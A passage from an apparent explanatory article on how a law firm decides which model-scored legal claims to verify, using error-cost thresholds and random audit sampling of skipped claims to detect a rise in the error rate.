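The cost of an error also varies between claims. A wrong page number might cost $20 in embarrassment, for a threshold of 50%, while a missed filing deadline might cost $50,000, for a threshold of 0.02%. No score in this field is accurate enough to justify leaving the deadline unchecked. Imperfect checks have a smaller effect on the threshold. If lawyers catch only 80% of the errors they look for, the threshold for a $400 error rises from 2.5% to 3.1%, and the firm should still check every group. The rule also counts only money, so it doesn't override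 a lawyer's professional duty to verify a citation before signing.

### Sampling what nobody checks

Once the firm skips some claims, it no longer learns how often those claims are wrong. A new model version could double the error rate in the skipped group, and the firm's records wouldn't show it because they cover only checked claims. The firm should therefore look up a random sample of the claims it would otherwise skip, using lawyers who don't know that the claims scored well.

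Suppose the firm would otherwise skip 600 claims a month because a missed error costs $150, but it checks 60 of them at random for $600. At an error rate of 5%, those checks find about three errors and avoid about $450 in losses, for a net cost of about $150 a month.

Sixty claims are too few to judge the error rate each month, so the firm should pool three months of results. In 180 claims, it would expect nine errors at the old rate and 18 if the rate doubled. If claims are independent, an alarm set at 15 errors would go off about 4% of the time even if the rate had not changed, and would catch a doubling about four times in five. When the alarm goes off, the firm should go back to checking the whole group until it has refitted the score.
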